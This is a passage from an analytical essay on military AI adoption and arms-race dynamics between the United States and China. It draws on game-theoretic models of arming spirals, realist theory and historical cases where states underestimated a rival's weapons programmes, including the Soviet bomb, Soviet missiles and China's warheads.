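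The war also gave Chinese observers reasons to think the Pentagon was struggling. Its dispute with Anthropic was public, and Horowitz thought China would be the winner if the U.S. military lost access to one of the best AI companies. Someone in Beijing could have cited the dispute to argue for patience, but *PLA Daily* argued for speed.

### Smaller wars as demonstrations

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang ask whether researchers have paid too little attention to conflicts other than those between great powers. One of their concerns is that such conflicts serve as testing grounds for military AI. Their main example is Ukraine, but their definition also covers the Iran war because it includes wars between a great power and a smaller state.

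They argue that using AI in these wars speeds up its development and spread, which intensifies the arms race between great powers in ways that make a war between them more likely.

They consider the claim about development and spread close to certain. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of the flight. The war has cut development cycles from years to months. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from it, and China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The PLA can therefore learn something from the war without fighting in it, though it still needs to train its own units.

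Kempkey and colleagues are much less sure about what follows. They think racing is likely to intensify, because rivals feel pressure to match a weapon that has worked in combat, and militaries elsewhere have moved money into drones and defences against them since the war in Ukraine. They call it "genuinely open" whether this makes a great-power war more likely, and say any increase may be modest. Cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers, which would make war less tempting. They also cite Scharre's view that this isn't a true arms race, and point out that arms races don't reliably lead to war. However, the United States and China are established rivals, and Kempkey and colleagues cite research that links arms races between such rivals to a markedly higher probability of war. All of these are qualitative judgements about the direction of an effect, without an estimate of its size.

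The strongest objection to the calming argument is the claim that a demonstration makes rivals race harder, since that claim would hold even if war never followed. The *PLA Daily* commentary, in which a military newspaper responded to another country's war by urging its own side to hurry, shows how this could begin. It is harder to show that money or new units followed. Kempkey and colleagues accept that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war, and Xi had made intelligentization a goal for the PLA years before the American campaign in Iran.

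## Why do militaries prepare for more than they expect?

Worst-case planning means preparing for the most dangerous thing a rival could plausibly do, even when something milder is more likely. People who dislike it call it military paranoia. Suppose a Pentagon planner reads everything available on the PLA and concludes that it is probably adopting AI slowly. If the calming argument is right, the planner can relax a little. Critics think the planner should prepare for a fast PLA anyway, because being caught by surprise would be far worse than preparing unnecessarily.

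The word "paranoia" covers insurance, organisational bias and misperception. A planner who judges the danger correctly and spends a reasonable amount on protection is buying insurance, which needs no correction. A military is biased if it prepares too much because preparation brings it money and status. A planner misperceives the rival by thinking it is faster or more hostile than it is. Better intelligence on the PLA could correct a misperception, but it would do little about bias.

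### The price of insurance

Suppose that preparing for a fast rival costs 8 units and prevents all of the 100 units of damage that a fast rival would do to an unprepared military. A planner who is 80 percent sure that the PLA is slow faces an expected loss of 20 units from not preparing, so spending 8 is worthwhile. The planner would have to be more than 92 percent sure to be better off not preparing.

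Believing that the rival is probably slow is therefore not enough. The public record on the PLA's adoption of language models is consistent with a lag of little more than a year or of many years, so it can't support 92 percent certainty that the PLA is slow.

Misperception and bias can lead to the same decision. Suppose the true chance of a fast rival is 5 percent, which is too low to justify the cost of preparing, 8. A planner who wrongly puts the chance at 15 percent will prepare. So will an armed service that knows the chance is 5 percent but pays only 2 of the 8 itself, with taxpayers covering the rest. A Chinese observer who saw only the new programme couldn't tell why it had been started.

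The 8 percent figure also assumes that a military has to prepare early or not at all. If it could wait for the rival to move and still avoid 60 of the 100, after paying for its late response, preparing early would save only 40 and would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 20 percent. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) argued that states with this kind of "margin of time and error" don't have to match every increase in a rival's arms. His example is the American dispute over whether to rush development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Even if the two sides had agreed on how likely a Soviet bomb was, they could still have disagreed about rushing, because they disagreed about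 how much damage it would do.

Geography affects the damage too. After the Napoleonic Wars, as Jervis describes, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to show its intentions, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. The United States is more like Britain. Charles Glaser pointed out in GW Research (2012) that distance, water and nuclear weapons can protect a state even from a richer and more powerful adversary. They give less protection to Taiwan, which is about a hundred miles from the Chinese mainland. A war there could end before a late American response had any effect.

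A slow military also has less of this margin, so evidence that the Pentagon is slow can become an argument for starting at once. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) calls American and European defence establishments rigid and slow-moving, and concludes that the balance of power could shift rapidly towards China unless they change dramatically. He compares the 300,000 military drones that the Pentagon wants by 2027 with a forecast of 8 to 15 million from Chinese manufacturers this year, though the Chinese figure seems to include civilian drones. He also discloses that he invests in Nvidia and many AI start-ups. His argument could be a case for good insurance, but it also has some of the marks of the other two.

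### How a small fear can spread

The chance that a rival moves fast depends partly on what the rival expects, whereas in the insurance example it was fixed. A small fear can therefore grow into a large one. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed how two governments that would both rather not arm can become certain to arm.

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. The table shows the payoffs for one of them.

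| | Rival arms | Rival doesn't arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −c | μ − c |
| Don't arm | −d | 0 |

Here c is this government's cost of arming, d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, and μ is the gain from being the only one armed. The cost includes political and moral costs as well as money, and each government knows only its own cost. If c is larger than μ, the government's favourite outcome is that nobody arms. If c is smaller than μ, it arms regardless of what the rival does.

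A government that thinks its rival will arm with probability p expects (1 − p)μ − c from arming and −pd from not arming. It therefore arms if

c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd

As an invented example, suppose d is 100, μ is 1, and each government's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80. Only a government with a cost below 1 wants to arm whatever its rival does, and the chance of facing one is 1.25 percent. That chance is enough to make a government with a cost of 2 arm as well. Each side knows this about the other, so each now puts the chance that its rival will arm at 2.8 percent, and governments with slightly higher costs have to arm too.

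| Step in the reasoning | Governments that arm | Chance that the rival is one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost below 1 | 1.25% |
| 2 | Cost below 2.2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | Cost below 3.8 | 4.7% |
| 4 | Cost below 5.7 | 7.1% |
| 5 | Cost below 8.0 | 10% |
| 10 | Cost below 31 | 39% |
| 14 | Cost below 79 | 99% |
| 15 | All | 100% |

Each government can work through these steps by reasoning alone, so the whole spiral can happen before anyone has bought anything. A government with a cost of 8, like the one in the insurance example, arms at the fifth step, even though it would much rather that neither side armed and thinks there is only a 1.25 percent chance that its rival is a determined aggressor.

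The result depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If F(c) is the chance that a government's cost is c or less, the condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c. When it holds, the spiral reaches every government, however small μ is. Roughly, the condition means that at every level of reluctance there are enough slightly less reluctant governments to fear. Costs spread evenly from 0 to 80 meet the condition.

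The condition fails if eager governments are rare. Suppose only 5 percent of possible governments have costs between 0 and 40, and the other 95 percent have costs between 40 and 80, spread evenly within each range. The spiral then stops almost at once, with about one government in 700 arming. Both sides could still arm, because each will arm if it is sure the other will, but this is no longer the only possible outcome.

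The spiral also can't start if everyone knows either government's preferences. The United States publishes much more about its military than China does, but to prevent the spiral it would have to reveal how much it wants to arm, which audits of slow procurement don't show.

Slow adoption could stop the spiral by reducing d, the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström assume that this loss is worse than paying for arms, even for the most reluctant government. That may be false if the rival needs ten years to get any use from its new weapons. If we drop their assumption and cut d from 100 to 60 in the example with evenly spread costs, the spiral stops with fewer than 5 percent of governments arming. This is probably the best reply to the model for those who argue that slow adoption calms the arms race. It works only if both governments think d is low and each thinks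 the other does too.

The model also leaves out time. Real governments buy weapons over many years and can watch each other as they do it. Jervis noted that when a state can withstand being exploited for a while, the two sides no longer have to choose at the same time, because it can wait to see what the other does. Its ability to wait also depends on how quickly it can notice and respond.

### How talk can help

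Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments talk before deciding whether to arm. Neither government has to do what it says, and each wants its rival unarmed, so both seem to have a reason to claim to be peaceful. If every government made that claim, it would carry no information. Talk can still work, though, if governments sort themselves in a slightly odd way.

"Very tough" governments have the lowest costs of arming, and "normal" governments, the great majority, have the highest. Both types call themselves doves, while the "fairly tough" governments in between call themselves hawks. If both sides call themselves hawks, neither arms. If only one does, both arm. If both call themselves doves, the normal governments stay unarmed and the very tough ones arm.

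Each kind of government has a reason to keep to this. A very tough government wants to arm against an unarmed rival, so it says dove to pass as peaceful. A normal one also says dove, because saying hawk would get it into more arms races. A fairly tough one mostly wants to avoid being unarmed when its rival arms, so it says hawk, after which it knows exactly what its rival will do.

After both governments have said "dove", neither can be facing a fairly tough government, the kind that would arm out of fear of very tough ones, because those governments have already identified themselves. Very tough governments will still arm, but a normal government now has much less to fear. As the governments that would arm regardless become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

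This result is fragile. Each government can always ignore what the other says, and in another stable pattern of talk, peace happens only about half the time. Normal governments also have to accept that a very tough one will sometimes deceive them. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one and later broke the agreement. Talk doesn't help at all if being the only one armed is so valuable that most governments would arm anyway. People who expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage believe something close to this about AI.

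### Possible threats and probable ones

Scholars disagree about whether governments weigh probabilities as the insurance example assumes. Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, argued that this disagreement divides realists, who see international politics as a competition between self-interested states. In neorealism, the theory of Kenneth Waltz and his followers, states respond to the mere possibility of attack. Brooks finds three reasons for this in their work: war can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of a rival's intentions now or later, and a state can count only on its own defences. In the alternative theory, which he calls "postclassical realism", states respond to how probable an attack is, and will give up some military safety for a large enough economic gain.

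Brooks suggests that a neorealist state may be using the minimax rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the insurance example, the worst outcome is a loss of 8 with preparation and 100 without it, so a minimax planner prepares whether the chance of a fast rival is one in two or one in a million. No evidence about the PLA's slowness could change that decision, so the calming argument can persuade only planners who weigh probabilities.

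Brooks also suggests an explanation from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. Its supporters find that people will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10. If officials think this way, evidence that the PLA is slow to adopt AI may reassure them less than it should, because it can lower the chance of a surprise but not eliminate it.

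Preparing for an unlikely danger doesn't by itself show that a state follows either rule. Kirshner writes in *Classical Realism in World Politics* that realists needn't believe war is likely, only that states have to treat it as a real possibility. The insurance planner also treats war as a real possibility, but stops adding preparations when they become too expensive.

### When the fear is a mistake

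Sometimes planners overlook the peaceful option. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a railway there, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

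He also describes two connected failures of empathy. Leaders may not see that arms they bought for defence frighten others, and may then take the rival's fearful response as proof of aggression. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning an attack had any reason to fear the new NATO alliance. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence that the Soviet Union planned to attack. Leaders who think this way believe that money is the only cost of more arms, so when in doubt they "play it safe" by buying them, which makes the security dilemma worse than it needs to be.

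Mistaking an aggressive state for an insecure one can do at least as much harm as the reverse. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, partly because of their beliefs about how the First World War had started. More empathy was the wrong response because Hitler's Germany wanted conquest.

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, proposed a test that covers both mistakes. He asked whether a build-up is a state's best policy, given the dangers it faces. If it is, the state should arm, even if this provokes a war. If it isn't, the build-up makes the state less safe, and the resulting race makes war unnecessarily likely. By this test, nearly all the twentieth-century build-ups he examined were mistakes.

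Glaser later argued in *Rational Theory of International Politics* that the answer depends on a state's own motives, its military capabilities, and what it knows about its adversary's motives. How quickly the PLA adopts AI affects only the capabilities. Even perfect knowledge of the PLA's slowness wouldn't reveal whether China is what Glaser calls greedy or merely insecure. The distinction matters because the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same show of strength may frighten an insecure one, as Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor*.

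### Is military AI "abnormal"?

Organisations can also prepare too much even when no one misjudges the rival. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks militaries adopt AI faster than civilian institutions do because of their incentives, ability to pass costs to others, and secrecy. All three could encourage worst-case planning, but his view that they speed up adoption fits less well with the evidence that military procurement is slow.

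Even small advantages matter in war, so commanders have good reason to plan for a capable enemy. Uncertainty about what AI can do makes them more anxious to get it early. Sullivan notes that under the Pentagon's acceleration strategy, the department is to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI also risk losing funding under the strategy.

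These incentives are strongest at the top and weaker at lower levels. Horowitz, who helped drive Replicator, told ChinaTalk that moving about 0.05 percent of the defence budget into the programme took more than 40 briefings to Congress. The warship captain who delayed an AI update mid-campaign also had an incentive to win, and he thought untested software made winning less likely. Pressure to adopt AI can even produce false adoption, since a unit required to include AI in an exercise can do so without learning to rely on it.

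Sullivan argues that the military can afford to back many weapons programmes at once because taxpayers pay when one fails. His example is the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies, and he thinks no business would accept such losses. This seems exaggerated, since AI companies themselves lose far more than those contracts were worth. Having several suppliers also proved useful when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic.

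Sullivan is more convincing about the harm to soldiers and civilians. Ukraine lets foreign companies test weapons at the front, where they get results quickly but Ukrainians suffer if something fails. Israeli forces used AI to increase the targets they identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan argues that more targets can mean many more lawful civilian deaths, because the law weighs civilian harm strike by strike. But Ukraine and Israel are at war. In peacetime, taxpayers may pay for failed programmes, while the military often has strong reason to resist successful ones, since a service that adopts drones may have to give up aircraft, posts and status.

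Secrecy could explain part of the conflict between Sullivan's account and the public record. The acceleration strategy has classified annexes, and courts often defer to the government on national security, so outsiders may be seeing the slow programmes and missing the fast ones. But secrecy can also slow adoption, because companies have to get their products onto classified networks and officials can hide a failing project instead of fixing it. Its effect on a rival is clearer than its effect on speed, because Chinese planners can't read the annexes either and may assume they contain something alarming.

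Sullivan's mechanisms are therefore better at explaining why militaries start and fund so many programmes than how quickly units use the results. This doesn't help the argument that slow adoption calms the arms race, since new programmes are mostly what a rival sees.

### What worst-case planning costs

Worst-case planning looks most affordable when a planner considers one threat at a time. If there are ten possible threats and each would cost 8 to prepare for, preparing for all of them costs 80. With a budget of 40, the military can cover only five, and it may have to leave out a threat with a 15 percent chance of happening, even though that is well above the 8 percent threshold. The military has to use the same money to prepare for a fast PLA, cyberattacks, ordinary missiles and a shortage of munitions.

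Under President Eisenhower, preparing for nuclear war made the United States less ready for other kinds of war. According to the Cato Institute (2013), he held down total military spending while building up the Air Force, so the money came out of the Army and Navy. Between 1954 and 1960, the Air Force's share of the budget rose from 33 to 45 percent, while the combined share of the Army and Navy fell from 65 to 51 percent.

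Preparation can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Suppose a new American programme costs 8 and provokes a Chinese response that does 12 of harm, for a total of 20. If the programme would prevent a loss of 100 should a fast rival emerge, it is worthwhile only when the chance of such a rival is above 20 percent. Planners can easily leave out the harm from the Chinese response because it appears in nobody's budget.

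Some worst cases also have no limit. In the same interview, Horowitz discussed the idea that China might step up espionage and sabotage against American AI companies as they got close to AGI. He expected some espionage but said that non-falsifiable threat arguments made him nervous. If someone doubts one form of attack, a person making the argument can always suggest a different one, so no evidence can settle the matter. Horowitz wanted people to specify what they meant by escalation.

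Horowitz's objection, which he made about attacks on companies, applies equally to the claim that the PLA may be adopting AI quickly in secret. If visible exercises are treated as evidence of fast adoption and their absence as evidence of concealment, nothing could count against the claim. A better version would name a capability, a date and the signs that should appear first, such as units training with the new system or changes to who approves a strike. If those signs didn't appear, planners should lower their estimate of the chance that the claim is true at least somewhat, because a military can't easily train large numbers of people in complete secrecy, although a well-hidden programme would still be possible.

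### When governments have accepted risk

Governments sometimes leave themselves less protected than they could be. In the early 1990s, neorealists predicted that Germany and Japan would build up their armed forces to balance American power. Brooks compared this prediction with what had happened by the middle of the decade. German defence spending had fallen every year after 1990, Japan had approved substantial cuts in 1995, and both had reaffirmed their alliances with the United States. The United States could have turned on them, but they didn't think this was probable enough to justify the expense of arming against it. Both have since raised their spending considerably, mainly in response to Russia and China, which the probabilistic theory would also predict.

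Ukraine took a greater risk when it gave up the roughly 1,900 nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union. The neorealist John Mearsheimer predicted in 1993 that it would remain a nuclear power, but by June 1996 it had sent the last of the warheads to Russia. Keeping them would have been expensive, and giving them up brought more than $900 million in promised American aid, relief from debts to Russia and nuclear fuel worth about $1 billion. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Planners elsewhere are unlikely to find the example reassuring, even though giving up the warheads may have been a reasonable choice for a government short of money in the 1990s.

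The Pentagon has also accepted risk. For years it spent about 1 percent of its budget on AI while American officials warned that China might be adopting it faster. If it had planned for the worst possible Chinese AI programme, it would have spent much more. It seems to weigh costs and probabilities, so believing that the PLA is slow could affect what it buys.

But Germany and Japan had a powerful ally to protect them, and Ukraine received payment. The United States and China have neither in their rivalry with each other. Early uses of AI are also cheap enough to be worth buying as insurance against even an unlikely danger. Confidence that the PLA is slow to adopt AI might persuade Congress to refuse $54.6 billion for autonomous systems, but it is much less likely to stop a command from trying out a language model.

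## How often have states underestimated a rival's weapons programme?

People who want the Pentagon to prepare for the PLA to adopt AI quickly, even if slow adoption is more likely, usually cite past cases in which the United States underestimated a rival. American officials expected a Soviet atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The US Navy thought Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. Throughout the 1960s, the Pentagon forecast fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union built.

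Some of these surprises were about invention, such as a rival's bomb working sooner than expected. Others were about adoption, when a rival fielded more of a weapon it already had, or used it better, than its opponents had predicted. The argument that slow adoption calms the arms race is compatible with fast progress in laboratories, so only surprises about adoption count directly against it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

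The CIA first estimated on 31 October 1946 that the Soviet Union would probably be able to produce a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. Over several later estimates, its analysts drifted towards 1953, so their forecasts became more precise but less accurate, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 the most probable, according to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. A committee of six agencies was still giving those dates in July 1949, the month before the Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August.

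Five days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust. According to Burr (2009), the CIA's analysts were so detached from scientific intelligence work that on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test, they produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

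The biggest mistake was about the Soviet Union's uranium supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could have, and concluded that it was too little for a large programme. They had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that Soviet miners were already working by 1946.

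The analysts did have a strong clue from a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and 30 tons a month could help to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts noticed that this contradicted the geological evidence, and they decided to trust the geological evidence.

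The same report included a worst case in which Soviet scientists had just reached the stage that the Americans reached in December 1942 and then went as fast as the Americans had. In that case, they could have a bomb in January 1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four months before this "absolute lower limit". Planning for the worst case would have helped, but the estimate relied on the same wrong assumption about uranium as the ordinary forecast.

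By July 1949 the evidence had improved, but it did not correct the estimated date of the first Soviet bomb. According to the State Department's covering note to that month's estimate, reliable intelligence now supported what had been educated guesses, and there was definite proof that the Soviet Union was starting to make heavy water on a large scale. A reactor that makes plutonium can use either heavy water or very pure graphite, and with heavy water alone the Soviets could not have had a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts had not heard even "low grade rumors" of suitable graphite, but they didn't rule it out. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor. The committee also expected the Soviets to exhaust the uranium in Saxony, in eastern Germany, in about a year, but miners were still digging it there in 1990.

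Espionage also helped the Soviet Union, but it explains only part of the error. Burr says that spying on the American project saved Soviet scientists a year or two. The most probable date in the forecast was nearly four years too late, so without any spies it would still have been wrong by about two years or more. In July 1950, five months after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on designs from the American project, CIA analysts still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from such spying.

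Many Americans also thought that Soviet industry was too backward to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, expected the Soviets to take 20 years, and Truman thought they would never succeed (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). The CIA's analysts were more careful, but they based their timetable on the American project and so left out the Soviets' advantage of knowing from the start that a bomb could be built.

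The size of the CIA's error about the first Soviet atomic bomb depends on which of its forecast dates is used. In October 1949 its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that he had been wrong by only "a few months". That was roughly true of the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but Senator Brian McMahon then read out the date it had thought most probable, which was much later.

The mistake also concerned only the first Soviet bomb, which came years earlier than expected but was not yet a nuclear force. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953, about four years after the test. The argument that slow adoption calms an arms race relies on this kind of delay, but the US Air Force overlooked it. A few weeks after the test, its intelligence staff estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver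 atomic weapons to the north-western United States.

The United States responded before the Soviet Union had built an arsenal. The Soviet test was one of the reasons for NSC 68, the April 1950 report in which officials called for a massive military build-up. Burr also argues that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean invasion of the South. Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the communist victory in China. Still, if Burr is right, an invention can change what governments dare to do long before their armed forces can make much use of it.

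### Iraq's hidden programme

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts generally thought Iraq needed five to ten years to build a nuclear bomb, unless it seized the reactor fuel that international inspectors were already checking. Inspectors who searched the country after the war found a far larger programme than expected. The American air campaign had begun with two nuclear sites on its target list, and the inspectors eventually found more than twenty. Many experts then thought Iraq had been one to three years from a bomb.

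The Iraqis put much of their effort into calutrons, machines that use huge magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb, then given them up because they wasted so much electricity, and much of the design was public. Western analysts were watching for centrifuges, the modern method, and hardly anyone expected a country to choose the old one. As with the Soviet bomb, analysts assumed that the rival would do what they would have done.

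Despite the programme's size, the International Atomic Energy Agency later found no sign that Iraq had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material of its own. Analysts had certainly underestimated how much Iraq was spending and building, but it is less clear that they had underestimated how soon it would succeed. Iraq never had a weapon to field, so the case provides no evidence of how fast its army could have adopted one.

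### DeepSeek's surprise

The closest parallel in AI is the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which upset the view that China was several years behind. Analysts had based that view partly on American investment and breakthroughs by American companies. DeepSeek said it had developed its model for about $6 million, using 2,000 chips. OpenAI had reportedly used 16,000 for its latest model. Investors sold AI shares, and the sector lost nearly $1 trillion in value, according to Project Ploughshares.

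The price was less surprising than it looked. It covered only the training run, not the cost of buying the chips, building the data centre and paying the researchers. DeepSeek had also used advanced Nvidia chips, some of which it could no longer buy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that month that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost close to what the general fall in prices would predict. Amodei sells a competing product and was arguing for tighter export controls on chips. If he was right, though, people who followed the models closely had much less reason to be surprised than investors or defence analysts.

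Current estimates put the best downloadable Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. These estimates use different methods from Amodei's, so they don't establish that the gap has narrowed since 2025, but they make the old assumption of a gap of several years look badly wrong.

DeepSeek was a surprise about an AI model rather than a fielded force, so in the simple model of leads it affects the head start but not the time each military needs for adoption. Suppose American officials believed they were three years ahead and that both militaries needed five years to adopt AI. They would have expected a lead of up to 60 percent of AI's full military benefit. With a head start of seven months, the lead would be at most 12 percent. That is a good reason to expect less from a lead in models, but it doesn't mean the PLA can train its units any faster.

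### Japanese aircraft and torpedoes

In 1941 the United States underestimated Japanese weapons that were already in service. The Zero, a naval fighter that could fly further and turn more tightly than its American opponents, had been fighting over China since the summer of 1940. Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, sent reports on it to Washington, where few people took them seriously. The Japanese navy had also spent years training with a torpedo that ran on pure oxygen and could travel about 20 kilometres at high speed, more than three times as far as its American equivalent. The US naval attaché in Tokyo heard about it in 1940 and reported it, but experts at home dismissed the report, partly because the British had tried pure oxygen and given it up as too dangerous.

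Before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy underestimated one specific weapon, the torpedo dropped from aircraft. In February 1941 the chief of naval operations, Admiral Harold Stark, told the fleet's commander that these torpedoes needed at least 75 feet of water. The harbour was only about 40 feet deep. In June the Navy Department warned that newer torpedoes could work in much shallower water and that no anchored ship could be assumed safe, but the fleet still didn't put up nets. The Japanese fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins to stop them diving too deep, and their crews practised low, slow drops in a shallow bay. On 7 December they torpedoed four battleships.

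These were mostly failures to believe evidence, partly because of racial prejudice about what Japanese engineers and pilots could do. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* also argued that the Americans had plenty of signs of an attack, but that these were mixed with a mass of irrelevant or misleading information and were easy to pick out only afterwards.

This case seriously weakens the calming argument, because Japan had adopted these weapons over several years and partly in public view, yet the United States largely wasted the time this gave it to prepare. The wooden fins also show that a navy that already has the aircraft, torpedoes and trained crews may need only months to make the last change that matters. The Pentagon was similarly quick to use Claude for targeting because Maven was already in place.

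### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

The best-known count of underestimates comes from the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter. In the early 1970s, many American writers on arms control believed that the Pentagon always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested this belief against 51 newly declassified forecasts from the annual statements in which the secretary of defence justified his programmes to Congress between 1962 and 1972. Each forecast gave a high and a low figure for how many missile launchers or bombers the Soviet Union would have several years later.

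| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the range was too high | Top of the range was too high | Average middle forecast, as a share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

Even these figures understate the forecasters' errors, because many of the missiles in each forecast already existed or were under construction when the forecast was made. Wohlstetter therefore also made the comparison using only missiles that were not yet under construction. The Soviet Union added three times as many of these new intercontinental missiles as the middle forecast predicted, and twice as many submarine-launched ones.

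The secretary of defence had assured Congress that the top of his range exceeded the highest figure in the national intelligence estimates. He thought this was cautious, but even the top of his range was usually too low.

Wohlstetter attributed the underestimates to Americans projecting their own strategic ideas onto the Soviet Union. Many Americans believed that about 200 missiles were enough to deter an attack because they could destroy the other side's cities. When the Soviet force reached roughly that number in 1964 and 1965, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said there was no sign that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. By mid-1967 they had 570 intercontinental missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* gives a more political reason, which is that the estimators failed to see how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed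 the United States. Khrushchev had held total military spending fairly steady, but the men who overthrew him in 1964 increased it.

Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, wrote the most famous reply in 1975. He thought it senseless to compete over numbers because extra nuclear weapons brought neither side any military or political gain, and compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill", according to his grandson, Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. That is a strong argument about whether the United States should have responded, but he did not challenge the numbers or the finding that officials had underestimated the build-up. In a later exchange of letters with Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of Wohlstetter's figures, the younger Warnke went further and accused Wohlstetter of cherry-picking numbers of missiles and ignoring other measures that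 mattered just as much.

The 51 forecasts are also not independent, because the Pentagon often forecast several years at once and repeated much the same forecast a year later. A single wrong belief about Soviet intentions could therefore produce dozens of the errors. In the earliest forecast that Wohlstetter plots, from February 1962, the Pentagon predicted between 350 and 650 intercontinental missiles by mid-1967, and the actual total of 570 fell within that range. His count is convincing evidence that officials got one large build-up wrong for most of a decade, but poor evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

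His period also began just after the "missile gap", when American officials had overestimated the Soviet missile force. The CIA's historians say the underestimates of the 1960s were about as large, in numbers of launchers, as the overestimates of the 1950s.

Still, this was a big surprise about adoption. The Soviet Union had working intercontinental missiles by 1962, but the Pentagon misjudged how many it would field. Forecasts were much more accurate over short periods because the forecasters could see silos under construction, each of which took about 18 months to finish. Their predictions for missiles already started were on average only 3 percent too low. The United States therefore had about a year and a half of reliable warning, and could only guess beyond that. Even that much warning may not be available today for AI, because military units can learn to use software without building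 anything as visible as a silo.

### China's warheads

More recently, the Pentagon underestimated how fast the PLA would add nuclear warheads. In September 2020 it estimated that China had a little over 200 and would at least double that number within ten years. In November 2021 it said that China could have 700 by 2027 and probably intended to have at least 1,000 by 2030. A year later it reported that China had already passed 400 in 2021, so by its own count the doubling it had expected within a decade had taken about a year.

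Part of the change was probably a correction. The Federation of American Scientists estimated from public sources in late 2020 that China had about 350 warheads. If that was closer to the truth, the Pentagon had started from too low a figure, and the real growth was slower than the rise in its estimates. China publishes no count, so the outcome used to judge the forecast is also an estimate. The forecast of "at least double" is also hard to prove wrong, because any larger number would satisfy it.

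But in the summer of 2021, independent researchers studying commercial satellite images found three new fields in the Chinese desert with roughly 300 missile silos between them. Nothing in the Pentagon's 2020 forecast had pointed to construction on that scale. Like the Soviet leaders after 1964, Xi seems to have decided to build a much larger force, which the Pentagon missed because it assumed China's earlier policy would continue.

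The growth has since slowed. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon said the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, though it still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. It also thought China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos, which leaves most of them empty.

This case is the best evidence here about the PLA. Western analysts often describe the PLA as cautious and bureaucratic, but the silos show that it can expand quickly once its leader decides that it should. However, China had been building warheads and missiles since the 1960s, and adding more required no new way of fighting. Under Horowitz's theory, we would expect a military to adopt something so familiar quickly. The PLA might be just as quick to copy a drone that already works, but the silos are weak evidence of how soon its commanders would hand decisions to software.

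### Why a list of failures gives no error rate

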